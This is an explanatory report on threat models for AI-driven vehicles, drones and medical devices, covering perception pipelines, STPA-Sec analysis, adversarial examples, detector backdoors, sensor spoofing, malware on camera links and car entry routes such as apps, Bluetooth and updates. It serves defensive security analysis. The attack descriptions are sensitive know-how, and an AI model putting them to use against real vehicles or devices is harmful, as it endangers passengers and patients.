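# Malware and side-channel attacks on AI-driven vehicles, aircraft and medical devices: threat models, attack surfaces and defences

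## How AI controls a vehicle, aircraft or medical device

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and acts on the physical world. Examples include self-driving cars, drones and insulin pumps that set doses using a glucose sensor. In many of these machines, a machine-learning model, which is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, now helps turn sensor readings into actions. An attacker who interferes with this process can cause a crash or an overdose without tampering with the brakes or the pump. To prevent such attacks, security engineers start with a threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and what that attacker can reach, know and do. To write one, they need to understand how the machine gets from a sensor reading to an action.

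Timing is one of the features that set vehicles, aircraft and medical devices apart from office computers, as Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They give the example of a protection relay in an electricity grid, which works on a four-millisecond cycle. One check for faked recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it cannot run within that cycle, however accurate it is. A car in city traffic, travelling at 15 metres per second, would cover 225 to 300 metres in that time.

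### From camera to brakes

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a delivery van has stalled in its lane, 60 metres ahead. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the stages through which software such as Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, would detect the van and apply the brakes.

The car's camera produces a stream of frames, each a grid of brightness and colour values with no distances. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, fires pulses of light and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. An object detector, a neural network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN, takes the camera frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class. Here it outputs one box around the van, with the class "vehicle". Detectors make mistakes even when nobody interferes. Jha and colleagues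 found that modern detectors mislabel or misplace objects for several frames in a row.

A single box doesn't show how an object is moving, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames. It predicts a box for every object it already follows and compares these predictions with the new detections. It scores each comparison by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes 100 pixels square are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives a score of 0.67. At an offset of 25 pixels the score falls to 0.6. Jha and colleagues count a detection as missed if its score against the true box is below 0.6. The tracker then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing of predictions and detections, and starts a new track for any detection left unpaired. For each track, a Kalman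 filter keeps a running estimate of the object's box. It smooths noisy measurements by predicting the next state and correcting that prediction when a new measurement arrives.

The software converts the smoothed boxes into positions, speeds and accelerations on the road. Sensor fusion combines these with the LiDAR's measurements into one model of the surroundings. A common method is a weighted average that gives the less noisy sensor more weight. If the van is 58.9 metres away according to the camera track and 58.4 according to the LiDAR, the fused distance will be close to 58.4, because laser ranging is much more precise. Engineers use the term perception for all the software up to this point, which turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds.

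The planner takes the list and the destination and works out a path and a speed. Jha and colleagues express the safety of the moment as a subtraction:

safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance

The safe distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and the stopping distance is how far it travels while braking as hard as is comfortable. At 15 metres per second, with comfortable braking of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. If the van is 60 metres away, the safety potential is 60 − 37.5 = 22.5 metres. A car that holds its speed uses up that margin in 1.5 seconds, after which it must brake harder than is comfortable to avoid the van. Even a brief error in the van's estimated position or speed can therefore matter.

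Once the planner calls for braking, a PID controller turns the request into a smooth series of brake values. It computes each value from the present error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). The values travel over the CAN bus, the shared wiring on which the vehicle's electronic control units (ECUs) exchange messages. ECUs are small computers that each run a function such as braking. A classic CAN message carries an identifier and up to eight bytes of data, but no field that proves who sent it. The brake ECU reads the message and raises the pressure in the brake lines.

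| Stage | Learned or conventional | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | Conventional firmware | Processors inside the sensors |
| Object detector | Learned | Central driving computer, on a graphics chip or similar accelerator |
| Tracker and Kalman filter | Conventional | Central driving computer |
| Sensor fusion | Conventional or learned | Central driving computer |
| Planner | Conventional, learned or a mixture | Central driving computer |
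| PID controller | Conventional | Central driving computer or a separate safety controller |
| Brake control unit | Conventional firmware | Microcontroller near the brakes |

Designs differ most in the middle rows. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a design with deep neural networks for perception and AI-driven methods for fusion. For planning, it lists both optimisation, in which software searches for the lowest-cost path, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which manoeuvres earn a reward. The design also includes a communication layer, through which the car exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment and the cloud. Some manufacturers have moved away from this modular arrangement. In 2024, Tesla moved its city driving to a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, so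 not every car on the road has a learned detector separate from a hand-written planner.

### The Kalman filter in one step

The filter repeatedly predicts the object's current position from its previous position and motion, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are.

Take the van again, and simplify by tracking only its distance. The last estimate was 60.0 metres, and the car is closing at 15 metres per second. A tenth of a second later the prediction is 60.0 − 1.5 = 58.5 metres. Say that this prediction has a typical error of 1 metre and the camera a typical error of 2 metres. The filter works with the squares of these errors, the variances, which are 1 and 4. The share of the disagreement that it accepts, the gain, is

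gain = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2

Now the camera measures 60.5 metres, two metres more than predicted. The filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way:

58.5 + 0.2 × (60.5 − 58.5) = 58.9 metres

If the van is really at 58.5 metres, the raw measurement is wrong by 2 metres and the corrected estimate by only 0.4. The variance of the estimate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Before the next frame, the filter increases the variance slightly, because the van might have moved in a way the prediction leaves out, and the loop starts again.

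All this rests on an assumption about the errors. The filter treats them as random noise with an average of zero, so that a reading two metres too long will meet, sooner or later, one that is too short. Jha and colleagues found that the errors in ordinary detectors' boxes do behave in roughly this way. But suppose that a knocked camera makes every reading 2 metres too long. With a constant gain of 0.2, the error in the estimate after n frames is

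2 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) metres

which is 0.4 metres after one frame and about 1.8 metres after ten, or one second. The filter has averaged faithfully and arrived at the wrong place. None of the readings would look strange on its own, since an error of 2 metres is typical for this camera. A filter that estimates speed as well would, for a while, register the slide as movement of the van. An attacker can produce the same one-sided error on purpose, and Jha and colleagues showed that errors within one standard deviation of the expected noise are enough to change an object's apparent path.

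### The same loop in an insulin pump and a drone

A blood-glucose system works much more slowly. The meter is often a sensor under the skin that takes a reading every few minutes and sends it to a phone by short-range radio. In a cloud-based design, the phone forwards the readings to a model on a remote server, which predicts the patient's glucose over the next half hour or longer and returns an insulin dose for the pump to deliver. Many commercial systems instead run the dosing algorithm on the phone or the pump, so that treatment continues if the connection to the server drops.

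The glucose filter predicts and corrects in the same way as the car's filter. From the recent trend, the last meal and the insulin already in the body, it might predict 150 milligrams per decilitre. If the sensor reads 160 and the gain is again 0.2, the estimate becomes 152. As in the car, the assumption that errors average zero can fail without an attacker. If a patient sleeps on the sensor, for example, the pressure can make it read too low for many minutes. The effects of an error are harder to undo than in the car, which can release its brakes at once. Nobody can withdraw insulin that the pump has already delivered, and it keeps lowering glucose for hours. A false reading that passes unchecked from meter to phone to pump can therefore do harm well after the readings have returned to normal.

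A drone runs the loop far faster. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration hundreds of times a second, and the flight controller adds up these measurements to predict position and attitude. Small errors also add up, so the prediction drifts. The controller corrects it with satellite positioning, perhaps five or ten times a second, and with readings from a barometer and a compass. The widely used open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot do this with an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. A chain of controllers then converts the gap between the estimated and desired positions into a tilt, and the tilt into motor speeds.

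All of that runs as conventional code on a small flight computer. When a drone uses a neural network to follow a person or find a landing pad, the network generally runs on a second, more powerful computer, which sends its results to the flight computer. Airliner autopilots also use conventional code for feedback control, and regulators certify that code before it flies. Large aircraft have used learned perception mainly in trials, such as Airbus's 2020 demonstration of take-off and landing guided by camera images.

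### How widely such systems are in use

Robotaxis are the most visible case. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It provided 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September, Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. Its fleet is still small for that mileage, at roughly 4,000 cars, with a reported plan for 20,000 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and has driven more than 390 million in total (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's third-quarter results).

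These cars sometimes get help from remote staff, which requires a data link into a working vehicle. In California alone, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per thousand miles, according to the regulator's data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

The cars also fail without an attacker. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market. Popa reported that an earlier recall over the same kind of error covered 3,871 vehicles, nearly the whole fleet, which Stumpf put at about 4,000 in October. Because the cars share software, a defect that an attacker finds in one car is present in thousands.

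The closest thing to a count of medical devices that use AI is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had more than 1,000 entries in January 2025 and has grown since. It counts products, not units in use, and most entries are programs that help doctors read medical images. A clinician sees a wrong result from one of these programs before it affects the patient, which is not the case with a pump that doses by itself.

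### Malware and four other kinds of interference

Malware is software that someone puts on a machine to act against its owner or users. On a vehicle's driving computer, it could alter camera frames before they reach the object detector, so that a stalled van appears to be pulling out of the lane. An implant is malicious code that an attacker places in a component before or while the component is in use. It often stays inactive until a trigger occurs.

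An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. The attacker does not need to put malicious code in the car or change its software. For example, a printed pattern on a van's rear doors might cause the car's detector to miss the van.

A model backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a detector might find every van except those with a certain sticker. From the roadside, this can look similar to an attack with an adversarial pattern, which exploits weaknesses that remain after training without tampering. To plant a backdoor, however, the attacker must tamper with the training data or the model beforehand.

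Fault injection means deliberately causing a hardware error, such as a changed bit or a skipped check. An attacker might disturb the chip's power supply or use Rowhammer, a technique that accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. If the changed bits belong to the detector's stored numbers, the car may stop recognising vans even though the copy of the model on its disk is unchanged.

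A side channel is information that leaks from a computation through its timing, power use, emissions or shared hardware. The attacker observes the system without changing how it behaves. For example, a car may brake for a van as usual, but an attacker who has measured the power use of the car's chip may have learned how its object detector is built. The attacker can then design a pattern for the van's doors that is more likely to make the detector miss the van.

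Real attacks combine these methods. The program Jha and colleagues built reaches the car as malware and computes small adversarial changes to the camera image. The result is false data injection, in which a system receives readings that are well formed but untrue. A roadside radio transmitter can also inject false data, without any malware in the car. These distinctions matter most when choosing a defence. A check that only approved code can run may keep malware out, but it doesn't protect against an adversarial pattern on the back of a van.

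## Drawing the system and describing the attacker

A threat model starts with the outcomes to prevent, which analysts call losses. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), a study of diagnostic and update systems in cars, lists four: death or injury of people or animals, loss of physical property, loss of non-physical property such as private data, and damage to the environment. That list would fit almost any vehicle, but the ranking depends on what the machine is for. For *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017), Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues brought two military commanders and two system designers together to discuss a small reconnaissance drone. The first loss the group named was harm to other operations caused by missing or wrong information from the drone, followed by the loss of classified equipment and any damage from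 a crash. By that ranking, a drone that returns undamaged but with false pictures has failed. The ranking also helps analysts decide which weaknesses can wait, since Carter and colleagues would leave one alone if it had no effect on the mission.

The next step is to draw the system, with a box for each component and an arrow for each flow of data. For the self-driving car that approaches a stalled van, arrows run from the camera and LiDAR to the driving computer, and from there over the CAN bus to the brake control unit. It is easier to forget the arrows for satellite positioning, map downloads, software updates, the garage's diagnostic socket and the link to remote staff. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data or code into it or read data out of it. For a medical device, the drawing has to include equipment that the developer may never have seen. Hallajiyan,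 Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD* that patients and clinics often connect the software to glucose meters and other devices after the sale, and that each brand has its own weaknesses.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where the receiving component should check data before relying on it. A software update crosses one when it reaches the car, which can check the manufacturer's digital signature. Camera frames cross another on their way to the driving computer. The camera link that Jha and colleagues chose to attack has no encryption or signatures, because of the volume of data and the tight time limits, so the computer can't tell whether someone has altered a frame on the way. The outermost boundary lies in front of the lens. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) notes that physical attacks on sensors act before authentication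 and encryption and so bypass both. A signature on a camera frame proves which camera sent it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a van shown in the frame was really on the road.

### The five steps of STPA-Sec

Analysts can use STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) to derive a list of dangerous situations from such a drawing. Young and Leveson (2013) presented it in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, building on a safety method called STPA. Older safety methods mostly look for broken parts. Failure mode and effects analysis examines one component at a time, while fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the carmaker BYD, argue in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* that both methods handle interactions between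 components poorly. This matters for attacks through the sensors, in which the filter, the planner and the brakes may all work as designed on false readings. In STPA-Sec, analysts first look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for what might cause them.

Hallajiyan and colleagues divide the method into five steps. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) describe a similar method for the automatic emergency brake of a self-driving car in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*.

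1. List the losses. Sharma and colleagues chose three: the car hits something that can move, it hits something fixed, or its passengers suffer injury without a collision, for instance through violent braking. At first they sorted objects by whether they were moving at the time. They gave that up because the wind can blow a dustbin into the road.

2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. One is that the car is closer than the minimum safe distance to an object ahead. For security, it also matters whether anyone would notice. In an analysis of car locks, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) separates a failure to lock that the owner can detect from one that goes undetected. Only the undetected failure puts the car and its contents at risk. The other costs the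 manufacturer some reputation.

3. Identify the control actions. Here there is one command, which sets the braking force anywhere from 0 to 100%. The controller sends it to the brakes, the brakes slow the car, and the sensors feed the result back to the controller through a program that estimates the car's state. Sharma and colleagues redrew this loop several times and decided to leave the finer detail for later.

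4. Work out when each action would be unsafe. A command can be missing when the car needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or too long or short. As the car approaches the van, it might fail to brake at all. It might brake a second late, which at 15 metres per second uses up 15 of its 22.5 metres of margin, or release the brakes too soon. On a clear road, it might brake hard with a lorry close behind.

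5. Set constraints that prevent these situations. One might be that the controller must command enough braking whenever a collision is imminent. The analyst then goes round the loop and looks for ways to break the constraint. Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, sorts the malicious ones into false commands, false feedback, disabled components and delayed or lost messages. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a falsified speed reading, which could make the controller brake too late.

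Khan's method has four steps and ends with the loss scenarios, while *RL-STPA* (2026), a version of the safety method for reinforcement learning, has five and ends with safety requirements. Khan also starts by assuming that an attacker is already inside the system, which changes the kind of defence the analysis produces. In his example, a fire sprinkler stays off because its controller receives false smoke readings. His remedy is a fire extinguisher, which works whatever the controller does. A car's equivalent might be an emergency brake with its own radar and no input from the driving computer.

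Hallajiyan and colleagues observe that device manufacturers can manage the first three steps from what they know of their product, but need security expertise for the last two. The group's SAMD tool partly automates those two steps. The result is a list of things that could go wrong, without their likelihood. Analysts need a separate method to rank the items, such as the numerical risk scores that many standards use.

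### Tracing an error from sensor to road

A false reading matters only if the error passes through the rest of the software. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) present the System Error Propagation Graph, which they devised to work out when this happens, and apply it to attacks from 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones.

The graph has three types of node: a physical attack, an error inside the system and a consequence in the world, such as a collision. Each node has a few coarse ratings. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably it appears from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds ordinary faults. Other ratings cover how close the effect is to the victim's car, whether the car is moving and whether the error changes over time. Each link between nodes has a condition, and the error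 passes only if the ratings meet that condition. One link can join several causes to several effects, so the graph can represent an attack that has to cause errors in both the camera and the LiDAR at once.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who fires laser pulses into a car's LiDAR so that a "ghost" vehicle appears ahead. The shortest path goes from false points to a false detection, then a planning error, then hard braking. However, the car brakes hard only if the ghost is close, and placing one within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and detectors.

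A ghost at medium distance can cause the same braking if it moves. If the false points produce a detection in most frames but fewer than nine out of ten, the error's continuity is medium at best under the graph's rules, which is enough to start a false track. The tracker bridges the missing frames and raises the continuity to high, as the prediction stage requires. The prediction software then extends the ghost's motion until it conflicts with the car's path, and the planner brakes hard. The attacker doesn't need to place a ghost close to the car, because tracking and prediction, which normally make driving smoother and safer, turn the intermittent detections into hard braking.

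The attack path also depends on sensor fusion, because the LiDAR's error has to outweigh what the camera detects. A defender could break the path at this step, for example by requiring the camera to confirm a new vehicle before the software predicts its trajectory. The software would then react more slowly to a real vehicle that the camera had missed.

The researchers built this qualitative graph by hand. Two of them drew each attack independently and then settled their differences, and 15 outside specialists gave feedback. The graph leaves out network attacks and cars in which one network turns images directly into driving commands. To use it for malware, an analyst would have to add entry points such as altered frames on the camera link. From there, the error could follow much the same path as one caused by a roadside attack. Its precision and continuity would probably be higher, since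 malware inside a car doesn't have to keep a beam on a moving target.

### Access, knowledge and goal

The same drawing can look safe or dangerous depending on the attacker. Three properties describe most attackers well enough for a threat model.

Access is what the attacker can reach. A remote attacker works over a mobile network or the internet and may reach many cars at once. A nearby attacker stands at the roadside with a laser, a radio transmitter or a printed pattern, and usually affects one car at a time. An attacker with physical access can touch the machine, for example in a garage. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a component or a model before it reaches the owner. Jha and colleagues point out that a car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers. An attacker can also combine these kinds of access. Higgins and colleagues observe that anyone can buy an autonomous vehicle, so an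 attacker can take one apart at home and use what they learn to attack another from the roadside.

Knowledge is what the attacker understands about the target. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker has to infer the model's behaviour by giving it inputs and observing the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, so a threat model that uses the term should state which parts the attacker knows.

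The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful defence. They may want to crash the vehicle, stop it, divert it, extort money from its operator or steal something. If someone shines a laser into a car's camera and the car pulls up safely, the outcome is fail-safe, meaning that the system stops or degrades without harm. That defeats an attacker who wanted a crash, but Higgins and colleagues warn that a stopped car is open to theft, so the same outcome would suit a robber. An extortionist may not need to harm anyone if a few stranded cars convince the operator that the rest of the fleet is also at risk. An attacker could also steal the AI model, which has commercial value and helps in designing later attacks. Smith and Ingram add three aims at the level of the AI component: slowing it down, flooding it with false positives and making it less accurate. A flood of false obstacles would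 suit an attacker who wants a car to stop, while a slow detector could contribute to a crash.

Descriptions of attacks often state that the attacker had "no access to the model's code". That can mean at least four different things:

| What the attacker lacks | What may still be possible |
|---|---|
| Source code | Studying open-source driving software such as Apollo, or extracting the compiled program and the model from a purchased car |
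| The model's weights (its learned numbers) | Feeding the model inputs and training a copy on its answers |
| Queries (a way to feed the model inputs and read its outputs) | Designing an attack on a similar model, in the hope that it also works on this one |
| Any software access to the victim's machine | Changing what the sensors receive, or measuring emissions from nearby |

An attacker who lacks one of these may still have the others. Someone with a published copy of the source code may not have the weights, and malware may be able to query a model even if the malware's author has never read the model's source code. Even a person at the roadside can make crude queries by placing an object near the road and watching whether the cars brake. Anyone who claims that secrecy protects a model should therefore specify what is secret and from whom.

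### Reasons to attack the AI instead of the brakes

Jha and colleagues describe malware that targets a car's AI instead of commanding the brakes or steering directly. They assume that encryption protects commands on the CAN bus and that intrusion detection monitors the traffic, while the camera link has no such protection. The malware therefore alters the camera image so that the car's own software issues the dangerous command. The command looks genuine to the brake control unit because it comes from the right sender in the right format.

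Altering sensor data also helps the attacker because other components rely on it. If the emergency brake uses the same camera as the planner, one false image can disable both, whereas a forged command to accelerate might still trigger the emergency brake. The attack is also easier to deny, since Jha and colleagues limit their small changes to short periods and investigators might attribute a crash to an ordinary detector error.

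These arguments depend on what is assumed about the bus. Jha and colleagues write that they "intentionally and explicitly skirt the problem of defining the threat model" and examine what an attacker could do with the source code and a live camera feed, both of which take effort to obtain. On a car whose CAN bus has no added protection, malware that reaches the right part of the bus can imitate the driving computer. It needs no knowledge of the object detector and doesn't have to wait for a suitable traffic situation, so attacking the AI is mostly unnecessary on such a car. Berdich and Groza's analysis of an emergency brake covers both manipulated sensor data and manipulated CAN commands.

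Encryption on the bus protects messages only from outsiders. Malware that controls the program responsible for brake commands can send its own with valid credentials. The argument that attackers would target the AI because commands are protected is therefore strongest when the malware is further upstream, in a camera or in a perception program that can't send commands itself. Closer to the controls, the main remaining reasons to attack the AI are deniability and the chance to deceive the backup systems at the same time.

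An attacker who does target the AI may not need adversarial examples. Smith and Ingram argue that conventional tampering is often more practical than gradient-based attacks for someone who already has access to the computer. Malware could delete the van from the detector's output without changing the image. A threat model that covers only adversarial images would leave out this attack.

### An attack as a policy

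An attacker with lasting access can manipulate a car repeatedly instead of relying on one perfectly timed image. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes an attacker who nudges the car until it reaches a chosen state. The paper represents a self-driving car as a state machine, with states such as Lane Keeping, Decelerating, Passing, Parking and Stopped. An attack policy specifies, for each state, which action the attacker should try to make the car take next. The attacker is grey-box, with full knowledge of the state machine but limited knowledge of the models used in each state.

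In state s, the attacker tries to induce an action a† and succeeds with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car behaves as it normally would. The probability that the car moves to state s′ is then

T̃(s, a†, s′) = α(s, a†) × 1[T(s, a†) = s′] + (1 − α(s, a†)) × Σₐ P(a | s) × 1[T(s, a) = s′]

T(s, a) is the state the car reaches when it takes action a in state s, and P(a | s) is the probability that an undisturbed car takes that action. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first half of the formula covers successful attacks and the second half covers failed ones. Choi and colleagues give the attacker a reward of 1 for the target state and 0 elsewhere, and discount later rewards so that reaching the target sooner is better. Standard methods for Markov decision processes, which are models of repeated choice under uncertainty, then yield the best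 policy.

A small example with invented probabilities shows how a defender can use the formula. Suppose a robber wants to bring a car from Lane Keeping to Stopped within two steps. The robber can take it either through Decelerating, by creating a false obstacle, or through Parking, by faking an emergency signal that makes the car pull over. Assume that an undisturbed car in Lane Keeping stays there.

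- The false obstacle makes the car decelerate with probability 0.6. Once it is decelerating, an attempt to make it stop succeeds with probability 0.5, and an undisturbed car would stop anyway with probability 0.2. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for this step, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the whole path.
- The fake signal makes the car pull over with probability only 0.2. After that, an attempt to make it stop succeeds with probability 0.8, and an undisturbed car would stop with probability 0.5. This step has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the whole path 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

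The robber chooses the false obstacle. Now suppose that the defender can afford to halve the attacker's success probability α on one link:

| Link hardened | Path through Decelerating | Path through Parking | Robber's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 18% | 36% |
| Lane Keeping to Decelerating | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Decelerating to Stopped | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| Lane Keeping to Parking | 36% | 9% | 36% |
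| Parking to Stopped | 36% | 14% | 36% |

Hardening the link from Lane Keeping to Decelerating helps most. Hardening the next link helps less, because a decelerating car sometimes stops without any attack. Attacks succeed most often on the link from Parking to Stopped, but hardening it alone achieves nothing because the robber wasn't going to use it. Even if hardening the Lane Keeping link made the false obstacle fail every time, the robber would switch to the fake signal and still succeed 18% of the time.

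The best attack in one state can depend on defences in another. If the defender cut α on the link from Decelerating to Stopped to 0.1, the first path's chance of success would fall to 0.6 × 0.28, or about 17%, and the robber would do better to use the fake signal from the start, even though nothing about Lane Keeping had changed. Choi and colleagues make the same point with their own car. Their text says the attacker favours the path with the smaller α, but α is the attacker's chance of success, so their formula implies the larger.

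What the attacker must do also depends on how the car normally responds to hazards. If its software brakes readily, a minor false obstacle may be enough to stop the car. If the software usually steers around hazards, the attacker may have to fake an obstruction across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues describe this as work in progress and test it on example configurations, not a real vehicle. They assume that the attacker knows every α and that a failed attack has no effect, whereas a real failed attack might push the car into a third action. A defender rarely knows these probabilities, but can try a range of values and check whether the same link always ranks first. Choi and colleagues leave open how to redesign the state machine. In the example, making the car stop less readily would reduce the robber's chances, but it would also make the car less likely to stop for a real van.

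## Tracing how malware gets in and spreads

The robber in that example could already reach the car's software or sensors, but an attacker using malware first needs a foothold, which is a component that runs the attacker's code or accepts the attacker's commands. The attacker then needs a path from that component to the driving computer or the brakes. In many cars that path leads through a gateway, a control unit that joins the car's internal networks and passes on only certain messages.

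### Eight routes into a car

| Route | What the attacker gains first | What still stands before the driving computer |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular link and cloud services | Owners' accounts and their remote commands, or code on the car's modem unit | The short list of commands the car accepts from the cloud; the gateway |
| Phone app | One owner's account, or secrets a developer left in the app | The server's own checks; the same list of commands |
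| Bluetooth and Wi-Fi | Code on the infotainment unit of a car within radio range | The gateway |
| Infotainment, by USB | The same unit, with its microphone and location data | The gateway |
| Diagnostic port | A place to send messages on an internal network | The gateway, if the port sits outside it; access codes on individual control units |
| Charging | Code on the charger, or a data link to the car's charging controller | The charging controller, then the gateway |
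| Software updates | Code on every control unit the update reaches | The signature check, and little after it |
| Suppliers | Code in a component before the car leaves the factory | Nothing, if the component is part of the driving computer |

An attack through the cloud may need no malware in the car. In February 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry took over the login servers behind two car brands' phone apps (The Hacker News, *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers*, 2026). An administrator console on the servers still had its default password. The researchers used the console to change the email address and password on a customer's account, then logged in through the ordinary app and received the same access tokens as the real owner. They then unlocked a consenting owner's car and started its engine. A victim would have noticed little,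 because the owner's app stayed logged in and the researchers could redirect the account's alerts to their own phone. The US systems were fixed about two hours after the researchers reported the problem. In Australia, Shah got in with administrator credentials that someone had left in the app's code.

Shah and Curry gained the ability to send the owner's commands, which unlock and start the car but don't steer it. Some cars, such as Teslas, also let the owner use a phone to summon the empty car across a car park. A threat model for such a car has to treat the owner's account as a driving control and record what else the car checks, such as whether the phone is nearby.

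The survey *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) cites an examination of Android car apps that found nearly 80% potentially vulnerable. "Potentially vulnerable" is a broad category, and a flaw in an app often exposes only the person who installed it, whereas a flaw in a server can expose every customer.

Attackers using Bluetooth or Wi-Fi must be close to the car. McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, describes PerfektBlue, a flaw that the Hungarian consultancy PCA Cyber Security found in car Bluetooth software. By pairing a phone with the car, an attacker could run any program on its infotainment unit. The victim had to approve something first, but PCA's Gianfranco Vinucci said there are several ways to trick people into doing so. PCA said the flaw has since been fixed. DeGeurin (2026), in *2 million cars at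 risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, reports that a different Bluetooth attack, which unlocks doors, put about two million cars at risk, including Honda, Toyota and Jeep models.

Malware can also reach the infotainment unit from a USB stick. Eric McDonald found that he could install his own software on his Honda Civic this way, and called the weakness "EvilValet" because a valet could do the same. Malware there can listen to the passengers, record where they go and change the route on the map. Tamás Pentz, also of PCA, told McManus that engineers can't isolate the unit completely, because functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and some control over the car. PCA showed in a separate study that an attacker can sometimes reach the steering through the infotainment unit.

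Charging gives a car another data connection. At Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on car equipment, the team Fuzzware.io earned $60,000 in January 2026 for taking over an Alpitronic fast charger through its charging plug (SecurityWeek, 2026). To harm a car, an attacker would have to go in the opposite direction, from a compromised charger into the car's charging controller, and then get past the gateway.

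The contest paid out $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws (Childs, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026), up from $886,250 for 49 a year earlier (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025). The rise doesn't prove that cars became weaker, since the number of flaws also depends on which products the organisers offer and how many teams enter. Still, teams exploited 37 of the 76 on the first day of the 2026 contest (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, 2026). SecurityWeek highlighted attacks on chargers, Tesla's infotainment system and Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars. A winning exploit gives an attacker initial access, but the attacker would still have to carry out the remaining steps of the attack.

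The diagnostic port under the dashboard gives mechanics, and anyone else in the driver's seat, a direct connection to the car's networks. A workshop's computer connects to many cars, so malware on it could reach all of them. Marcus Nohlberg warned in the University of Skövde's *Major gaps in cybersecurity at auto workshops* (2024) that much of the vehicle fleet could be open to attack or already breached. His study examined what workshops know about security, so the possibility that cars have already been breached remains a suspicion. Some thieves bypass the port, as when they stole security researcher Ian Tabor's car by reaching the wiring behind a headlight.

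Updates give an attacker the widest reach. Manufacturers sign them, but the signature doesn't help if the attacker is the manufacturer or someone with its signing key. An Australian television documentary commissioned Fortify Labs to show what such access would allow on a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) states that the work simulated a manufacturer's access, not a break-in. The testers could control the lights and audio and surveil the cabin, according to Paganini's *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (2026). BYD objected that the hacker had tapped into the car's wiring, as Carscoops reported in *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). Fortify Labs did not claim that a stranger could get in remotely, so the objection matters less to a buyer who wants to know what the manufacturer could do.

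A Norwegian investigation raised the same question about Chinese-built electric buses, whose makers had kept remote access to some systems through a cellular connection. The authorities feared that somebody could shut the buses down, rather than take over the driving. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) therefore rates fleet shutdowns and data theft as more realistic than hijacking. An attacker could stop a thousand vehicles with one command that works on all of them, without controlling their steering.

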